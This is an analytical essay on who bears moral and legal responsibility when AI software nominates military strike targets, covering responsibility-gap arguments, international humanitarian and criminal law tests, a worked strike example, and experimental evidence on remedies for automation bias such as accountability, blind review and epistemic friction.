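Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for some of the things machines do, however much evidence there is. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may change its own rules, so its maker and its user may both be unable to do so. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it unfair to blame a programmer who had warned of the risks, or a commander who couldn't control which targets the weapon selected. He also thought it pointless to punish a machine, since it can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to answer for civilian deaths.

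Both arguments concern machines that act alone. When software only nominates a target, the person who approves it has the control that Sparrow's commander lacks. It is also easier to say whose act the attack was, because an officer who orders a particular building bombed has plainly acted. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which a strike by an autonomous weapon could legally count as the weapon's own act.

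Approvers may not know why the program picked the building and may have no time to find out, so Matthias's argument still has some force. But the reason for their ignorance matters. Although nobody chooses exactly how a learning machine will surprise its users, someone does choose to give reviewers 20 seconds per target or to leave the sources out of the file, so the people who designed the procedure are also responsible. Approvers who know they can't check a nomination and approve it anyway have also taken a risk they understand.

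Sometimes nobody is to blame for civilian deaths, because everyone can check carefully and still be wrong when the evidence is misleading. This isn't a gap in responsibility, and it happened long before armies used AI.

### The legal tests

A state is responsible for its forces' violations of international humanitarian law even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Criminal law is much narrower, so an attack can be unlawful without anyone having committed a war crime.

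The duty most relevant to checking is to take *precautions in attack*. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. According to Just Security, the United States hasn't joined the treaty, but this rule is widely recognised as binding on all states. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The duty concerns conduct, so an approver can meet it by checking carefully or breach it by not checking, however responsible they feel.

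The *reasonable commander* standard applies mainly to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains that the standard compares a commander's decision with what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions. The comparison is based on the information available at the time, so an honest mistake isn't automatically a violation. But sincerely trusting a program isn't enough if a competent commander would have asked how often it was wrong.

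A war crime conviction also depends on the *mental element*, which under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally means intent and knowledge. To convict someone of attacking civilians, the court must find that they meant to attack people they knew to be civilians. The United States and Israel haven't joined the ICC, but it claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza.

*Command responsibility* covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the ICC's statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes. The statute sets a stricter test for civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, though Just Security describes this test as applying to commanders.

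### Could a court convict someone who trusted the machine?

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle and asks its operator for permission to fire. The operator agrees. He concludes that the operator probably lacked the knowledge and intent that the ICC requires, because she believed the machine. ICC judges have treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area.

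Relying on software could also protect someone who badly underestimates the harm to bystanders. The ICC's rules on excessive civilian harm require that the accused personally judged the harm to be excessive. An approver who accepts a program's estimate of no civilian deaths probably never made that judgement.

Under these rules, an approver who watches the video, sees a family and goes ahead is in much greater legal danger than one who never opens it. One possible remedy is to treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, so that people who strongly suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it can't benefit from their ignorance. According to Coco's 2023 article, no ICC judgment had endorsed this reading. The remedy also wouldn't cover someone who trusted the program completely, because that person suspected nothing.

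Other courts have set a lower threshold. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, meaning that the accused foresaw that civilians might be hit and accepted that risk. Carelessness alone wasn't enough. Under this standard, someone who approved a strike despite real reasons to doubt the machine could be guilty.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether the law should accept gaps in accountability. She is replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that a gap created by autonomous weapon systems (AWS) is a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. He points out that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime.

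Bo grants that mistakes made without intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes, which suggests that an approver who sincerely relied on a system would usually escape conviction. But she objects to treating the existing accountability gap as inevitable. Drawing on the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, she describes how everyone in a targeting process can avoid feeling guilty. The person preparing the target may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the information was good. This illustrates displacement of responsibility, but it describes what people could tell themselves and doesn't measure what they felt.

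Bo also doubts that anyone can neatly compare human and machine errors, because one often leads to the other and there are few statistics on human mistakes in targeting. This gives Heller less reason to be confident that machines will make fewer mistakes, but it also means Bo can't show that AI widens the gap.

Bo expects courts to focus less on people who deliberately attack civilians and more on supervisors who fail to intervene, and to ask what risks those supervisors could foresee. This is a prediction, since she knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. ICC judges would struggle to make this change alone because the court's statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise.

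### One strike, three people

In one version of the earlier example, software has marked a family's three-storey building as a command post, and the analyst, the lawyer and the approver are all American soldiers. The analyst has that morning's drone video, which shows children leaving with schoolbags, but she doesn't open it because she assumes the program has taken it into account. The lawyer reads a file that calls the building a confirmed command post and, without asking who confirmed this, writes that the law permits an attack. The approver knows that one in ten of the program's nominations in this city has proved wrong. He approves the strike in under a minute, although it isn't urgent.

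The attack breaches the duty to take precautions, because someone could easily have watched the video. That duty clearly applies to the approver, who decided on the attack, and less clearly to the analyst, whose role was to supply information. Criminal law treats the three differently. Besides war crimes, the table includes dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law. Just Security describes it as a more realistic basis for prosecution after a mistaken strike such as the one on the school in Minab. It requires only that someone neglected a duty they knew or should have known about.

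| Person | War crime under the ICC's statute | War crime if recklessness is enough | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | No, because she didn't know that civilians lived there | Probably not, because she never considered the possibility | Likely, if watching the video was part of her job |
| Lawyer | No, because he believed the file | Probably not, because nothing made him doubt it | Possible, if he was supposed to ask what the classification was based on |
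| Approver | Probably not, because a one-in-ten risk is far from near-certainty | Possible, because he knew of the risk and accepted it | Possible, if his duties included making sure that someone had checked |

The approver's recklessness is the hardest to judge. Every attack carries some risk of error, and no treaty sets a percentage above which accepting that risk becomes a crime. A prosecutor's best argument would be that the approver could easily have reduced the risk.

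None of these answers depends on how the three people feel. The approver is closer to having committed a war crime than the analyst is, even though he may feel no guilt and she may never forgive herself. Moral judgement can be harsher than the ICC's rules here. By Thompson's test, the analyst shares responsibility for the deaths because she should have watched the video.

If a commander had told the staff to clear 100 nominations per shift, his order would help to explain why nobody looked, yet he could easily escape punishment. Command responsibility depends on a crime by his subordinates, and on these facts they may not have committed one. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accessories to such software. Coco (2026) suggests a more direct route for autonomous weapons. If recklessness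 is enough, a court could convict a general who deploys one knowing that it has previously mistaken civilians for fighters. The same reasoning might cover a commander who knows that his targeting software makes such mistakes and leaves his staff no time to catch them.

Some proposals would assign liability without requiring a guilty mind. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes Luciano Floridi's model, which would hold those who design, deploy or supervise a system collectively liable if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Prosecutors would not have to find a single culprit, and armies could become more careful about what they buy. But a court that punished every member of a team equally would ignore the differences between the analyst, the lawyer and the approver.

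### "Humans will always make final decisions"

Armed forces usually answer these worries by saying that a person decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American operations against Iran, said on 11 March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. DefenseScoop reported that American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, or roughly 460 a day. In April, Cooper told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

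There is a legal basis for holding an approver responsible even if he doesn't feel responsible. Coco's 2026 article notes that a United Nations group of government experts has advised that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they can't transfer accountability to machines. On this view, an approver can't escape responsibility by blaming the software.

Critics reply that a signature can create an appearance of control. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that a person's authorisation can become a "nominal input". In her view, software that turns raw information into a target ready for attack deprives its users of the context they need to judge whether the attack is lawful. Their approval then makes the system look legitimate to the public without making anyone more careful. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) adds that the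 law may hold these users responsible for outcomes they couldn't realistically predict or prevent, which would put them in a moral crumple zone.

Villar's argument is too sweeping if it covers every system that nominates targets. An officer who can open the video, question the analyst and spend an hour on a nomination doesn't lack context just because a program suggested the target. Her criticism fits B.'s 20-second checks much better. Cooper's statement doesn't answer that criticism, because a person could make every final decision and still know almost nothing about most of the targets. To judge between Villar and Cooper, we would need to know how long approvers spend on each file, what they can see and how often they reject a nomination. Even a low rejection rate would be ambiguous, since approvers might be accepting everything without scrutiny, or earlier reviewers might have already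 removed the bad nominations.

### Is some detachment useful?

There is a case for keeping part of the moral buffer. Fear, anger and exhaustion can all make people judge badly. Heller counts negative emotions among the human weaknesses that autonomous weapons would avoid, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI can process information without sleep or "succumbing to human stressors". B. gave a similar reason for trusting the machine over grieving soldiers. A calmer approver might notice a detail that an angry one misses. She might also suffer less afterwards, and her suffering wouldn't undo any deaths.

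The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), an advocacy group, argues that evidence from recent conflicts contradicts the claim that AI leads to more rational and less emotional decisions. But high civilian casualties don't show that the people approving strikes were too calm, because permissive rules could have the same result. No one seems to have studied whether calm approvers catch fewer wrongly nominated targets than troubled ones.

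Another reply is that discomfort is useful because it prompts people to check. Dorsey comes close to this view when she writes that proportionality judgements are difficult and that the difficulty is "intentional", given what is at stake. She also worries that software will put more psychological distance between commanders and their decisions. But she bases her remark about difficulty on conversations with senior military lawyers, and a judgement can be difficult without being distressing.

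Discomfort can also make people look away. If members of the strike cell Talon Anvil turned their drone's camera aside to avoid seeing a bomb land, their unease left them with less information about whom they had hit.

Detachment is easier to defend if it means staying calm than if it means disowning the decision. A surgeon can operate calmly without thinking that the scalpel made the cut, and an officer approving a strike could likewise stay calm and still regard it as hers. How she feels afterwards is a separate matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's particular kind of regret *agent-regret*. An army that shielded its officers even from this regret might spare them pain, but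 it would also make it easier for them to forget that they had killed someone.

An approver's unease can protect the people in the building only if it comes before the strike and she can act on it. If she has no video to check and forty more nominations waiting, unease won't help her find the mistake.

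## What would make a person own a decision that a machine proposed?

Armies can change what an approver sees on her screen or the procedure she follows. Either change may make her feel that a strike is her own doing, check it more carefully, both, or neither. Nearly all experiments on remedies have measured checking and errors, so a remedy that improves both may still leave a careful officer thinking that the machine decided.

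### Having to justify a decision

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to tell people in advance that they will have to justify what they do. This should counter automation bias and social loafing, because people who expect to be questioned have a reason to look for mistakes before anyone else finds them.

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that missed some events and gave some false instructions. Different groups were accountable for different parts of their performance, and one group was accountable for none. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer false instructions. Students accountable only for tracking, or keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, did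 not benefit in this way. By the same logic, making an officer accountable for how many files she clears wouldn't make her check them better.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 1998 and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to perform well. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. Pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little, and the same could be true of officers.

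*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* comes closest to testing whether accountability helps with lethal decisions. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. This is encouraging, but the students all knew that nobody would die, and there were probably only about 13 of them for each combination of reliability and accountability.

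*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on office and customer-service work with 1,370 people. In the first, participants imagined working at a marketing agency and checked social-media posts written by AI. Some were told that they were responsible for verifying the posts and would have to justify their work to a manager. Across the experiments, people with less accountability for checking were more complacent, and complacent people were more inclined to accept false output. The link between complacency and accepting false output was weaker when people answered for results than when they answered for following a procedure. Le and Kunz think that people who answer for procedure can mistake completing the steps for checking the content.

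Armies would struggle to copy that arrangement. Many reviewers never learn whether a strike hit the right people, and judging them by results would punish careful analysts who had misleading evidence. Armies could instead hold reviewers accountable for whether they looked at the sources and what they concluded from them.

Accountability can also backfire, because people may choose whatever is easiest to defend to the person questioning them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may rely more on an algorithm because they expect their questioner to value its objectivity. An approver whose commander trusts the software could find "the system rated it highly" the safest answer. And in a 1989 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who were held accountable used more of the available information,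 including irrelevant information.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

A reviewer could write down her own conclusion before the software shows its answer. This is a remedy for automation bias, and it might also reduce displacement of responsibility, because she would have her own judgement to defend or abandon.

The order may matter because a wrong answer can mislead even experts. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80 per cent to 45 per cent when an AI gave them an incorrect result. The accuracy of less experienced radiologists fell to about 22 per cent.

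Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on healthier ingredients for a meal. One was to have people make their own choice before seeing the advice. Taken together, the three methods led people to rely less on wrong advice than they did when simply given explanations, but people most disliked the designs that were most effective.

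Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists for *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to a view first may therefore help people resist the machine's errors, but also make them less willing to correct their own.

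Making an initial decision before hearing a machine's advice may not do much to keep people from deferring to it. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers decided before they heard the robot's random advice, yet reversed most of the decisions the robot disputed. The experiment had no group that heard the advice first, so we can't tell whether deciding first helped at all.

An analyst often has no opinion about a building until targeting software nominates it. The software could still show her the location and recent pictures but withhold its label and score until she has written down what she thinks the building is. She would know that the software had nominated the building for some reason. Mixing in buildings it hadn't nominated would weaken that clue but give her more work.

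### Blind independent review

In a blind review, a second person examines the evidence without knowing what the first concluded. This makes it harder to rely on a colleague and so addresses both diffusion of responsibility and social loafing.

In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, knowing the first one's conclusion. Spanish police then traced the print to another man. The second and third examiners had added confidence without much independent evidence, as several reviewers may have done with the school in Minab. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some fingerprint cases.

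The experimental support is modest. Second inspectors who were blind to the first inspector's results showed no sign of loafing on Cymek's mock mammograms, and blind readers of real mammograms were only marginally better at finding cancers than unblinded readers.

Blind review takes roughly twice the labour, and someone has to settle the disagreements. The second reviewer would also need at least one source that the first did not use, or both could repeat the same error in a database.

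### One name for each check

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name a specific person as accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets. They also want people to review each target carefully at every stage, and the software to keep readable records of how it reached its output. Their policy memo reports no test of these measures.

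Naming one person as responsible for a decision should counter diffusion, because she can't assume that checking it is someone else's job. Le and Kunz found that complacent people were even less willing to oversee AI output when their task depended on colleagues. Cymek's volunteers monitored about as well in pairs as alone when they expected individual feedback. Neither result shows that writing a name on a file would counter diffusion, because Cymek's volunteers expected someone to examine their own performance.

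Making one person responsible for the whole engagement could leave everyone else feeling that the decision belongs to that person. Making a different person responsible for each check avoids this but may leave gaps between the checks. The radar crew over Iraq in 1994 had assigned duties, but neither of two controllers took responsibility for the helicopters. Someone would therefore have to answer for the whole engagement, in addition to the people who answer for each check.

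Cummings points out that no algorithm can account for every situation, so people still need to check its output. But requiring a review at every stage could bring back the diffusion of responsibility that naming people was supposed to prevent.

### Epistemic friction

Jovchevski and colleagues use the term *epistemic friction* for features that make a user stop and think about a recommendation before accepting it. They are mainly concerned with people who have seen contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway. Unlike people who never looked at the evidence and need a reason to do so, these people need a reason to trust the machine less. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two designs from earlier papers, one of which Buijsman co-wrote.

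A *reflection machine* generates questions for its user. It might prompt an analyst to consider what else the building could be, or which fact would change her mind. Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to defer to it in turn because it doesn't supply an answer.

A *defeater* gives a reason to doubt the machine's recommendation. An undercutting defeater challenges the evidence behind it, for instance by showing that the newest picture in the file is ten years old. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, for instance by showing a painted sports field beside the supposed naval building. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer the rebutting kind for countering automation bias. It is harder to build because the system must find the contrary evidence and interpret it correctly.

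Their case for both designs is largely conceptual, and older experiments give reasons for caution. In a simulated-flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid for half of them. This made no detectable difference to their errors, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify the instructions. Students whose training described the two typical errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

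Cordula Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Check the Box!*, an experiment where 93 people selected job applicants with an AI's help. Those warned about possible errors in the system checked more, while those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. Telling people specifically how a machine fails may therefore increase checking more than reminding them of their duty. Explanations from the machine are less dependable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations failed to reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, and sometimes increased it.

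Friction also takes time and attention, and people learn to click through it. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest asking users unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what they have written, but accept that too many defeaters could overload them. They don't recommend reflection machines for decisions that people must make within seconds.

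Human intervention can make results worse, too. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick when launching from an aircraft carrier because the computer sets the right angle more reliably. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible for it. But designers can specify a good launch in advance. The case for not intervening is weaker when a program labels a building, because the program may lack the one fact that matters.

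### What researchers have tested

No study seems to have tested any of these measures on real strike decisions.

| Measure | Mechanism it addresses | Where researchers tested it | Lethal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance accountability | Automation bias, social loafing | Simulated flights, office and service work, combat identification | Simulation only |
| Judgement before the machine's | Automation bias, displacement | Meal choices, animal X-rays | No known test against seeing the machine's answer first |
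| Blind independent review | Diffusion, social loafing | Mock and real mammograms | No known test |
| A named person for each check | Diffusion | Individual feedback on simulated monitoring, a related measure | No known test |
| Epistemic friction | Automation bias | Simple "Verify" prompts in simulated flights | No known test |

### When labels made no difference

An Australian study suggests that people don't always follow what a machine displays. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked trainee officers to play a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and showed a stranger appear and bring out an object. The trainees were supposed to shoot people who produced a rifle or gun, but not those with a camera or phone.

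Some clips had correct text labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The labels imitated those of a vision system, which detects and names objects on a screen. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing in one series of clips and gender in the other. Each trainee saw 12 of the 24 clips. Fifty-four watched clear versions, and another 27 watched darker, blurred ones.

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either the clear or the blurred series. Trainees chose correctly 78 per cent of the time with clear pictures and 69 per cent with blurred ones, and were usually confident even when they were wrong.

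The study was too small to rule out effects of the labels that would matter in combat. In one series of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a right decision in a typical case was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with none, and even that gap was not statistically significant. About half of the labels were wrong, so trainees had good reason to ignore them, and many said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. A program that was right nine times in ten would earn more trust, and its rare errors might be more dangerous. The clips were also simple and unhurried, and the labels named an object without recommending a shot.

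Trainees who trusted their own eyes were sometimes wrong. With clear pictures, replacing a soldier's rifle with an unusually shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a right decision from 94 to 32 per cent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that trainees hesitated to fire, but their figures seem to show the opposite. With clear pictures, about 31 per cent of decisions to shoot were wrong, compared with 4 per cent of decisions to hold fire. A correct label could have prevented some of those mistakes if trainees had believed it.

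The study suggests that remedies for over-reliance are less urgent where people can see the relevant fact and have time to check it themselves. They matter more for an officer who sees only coordinates and a score, because she can't compare the machine's perception with her own. The study didn't measure how responsible people felt, and the researchers recommend raising the stakes in future experiments to see whether people shift blame onto the AI.

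### The measures in one targeting chain

Suppose the software again marks the family's three-storey building as a command post, and the army has adopted all five measures. A second analyst has joined the chain, and everyone knows an inspector will question them about a random sample of their files.

| Reviewer | Sees | Signs | Can't assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | Recent video and pictures, without the program's label or score | What she thinks the building is, and why | That the program took the video into account |
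| Second analyst | The same pictures and one source outside the target database, but not the first analyst's answer | A separate judgement | That a colleague has already settled it |
| Lawyer | Both judgements, any disagreement and the date of each source | That the law permits the attack if certain listed facts are true | That "confirmed" means somebody confirmed it |
| Collateral-damage specialist | Who enters and leaves, before the program's estimate | Her own estimate of civilians present | That an estimate of zero means somebody looked |
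| Approver | The best evidence against the target and a list of checks nobody made | Her reasons for attacking this building | That five signatures mean five checks |

The first analyst sees children leaving with schoolbags and writes "probably homes". The program displays "command post" only after that, and both assessments stay in the file. The approver can't resolve the contradiction by writing that the program is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such an answer replaces reasons about the particular case with a belief about the machine. They want the approver to take "deliberative ownership" of the decision, which means thinking it through and endorsing it for her own reasons.

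The arrangement would still fail if the video showed nothing unusual and every other source repeated the same old error. It would also be slow. If the two analysts each spent half an hour on a building, 340 targets a day would take them 340 hours, or about 43 eight-hour shifts, not counting the time of the lawyer or anyone else. An army could reserve the full procedure for fixed buildings that it has time to study, and use a shorter one for a launcher that is about to fire. Otherwise, it would have to find more analysts or attack fewer targets.

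### A name without the power to refuse

Critics could object that all this only produces a better-documented scapegoat. If an approver has 20 seconds, no video and a commander who wants the list cleared, an army that names her puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over, and the family is no safer.

The objection holds if naming people is the only measure. Tech Policy Press's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time, productivity targets and the burden of questioning a system can make acceptance routine. Calling this a bias can be unfair to the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the analysts who used Lavender had no reasonable time to verify its output, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation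 bias.

A formal right to reject a proposal is also not enough. People left with a single option felt much less responsible for a simulated drone crash than people with several, and an approver who finds every rejection very burdensome has little more choice than the people with one option. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that demanding a lengthy justification for disagreeing with a system makes its output the default. If an army wants written reasons, it should demand at least as much explanation for an approval as for a rejection.

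The objection doesn't rule out naming people who have the time, the sources and the authority to stop a strike. It also suggests naming more people. The commander who sets the pace could sign for how many minutes each file gets, and whoever sets the program's threshold could sign for the error rate they accepted. Investigators could then ask the approver why she didn't open the video and her commander whether she had time to.

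An army could test whether officers are really free to reject a machine's nominations by tracking what happens to those who do. If they lose promotions or are moved to other work, their colleagues will learn not to refuse, even if the procedure allows it.
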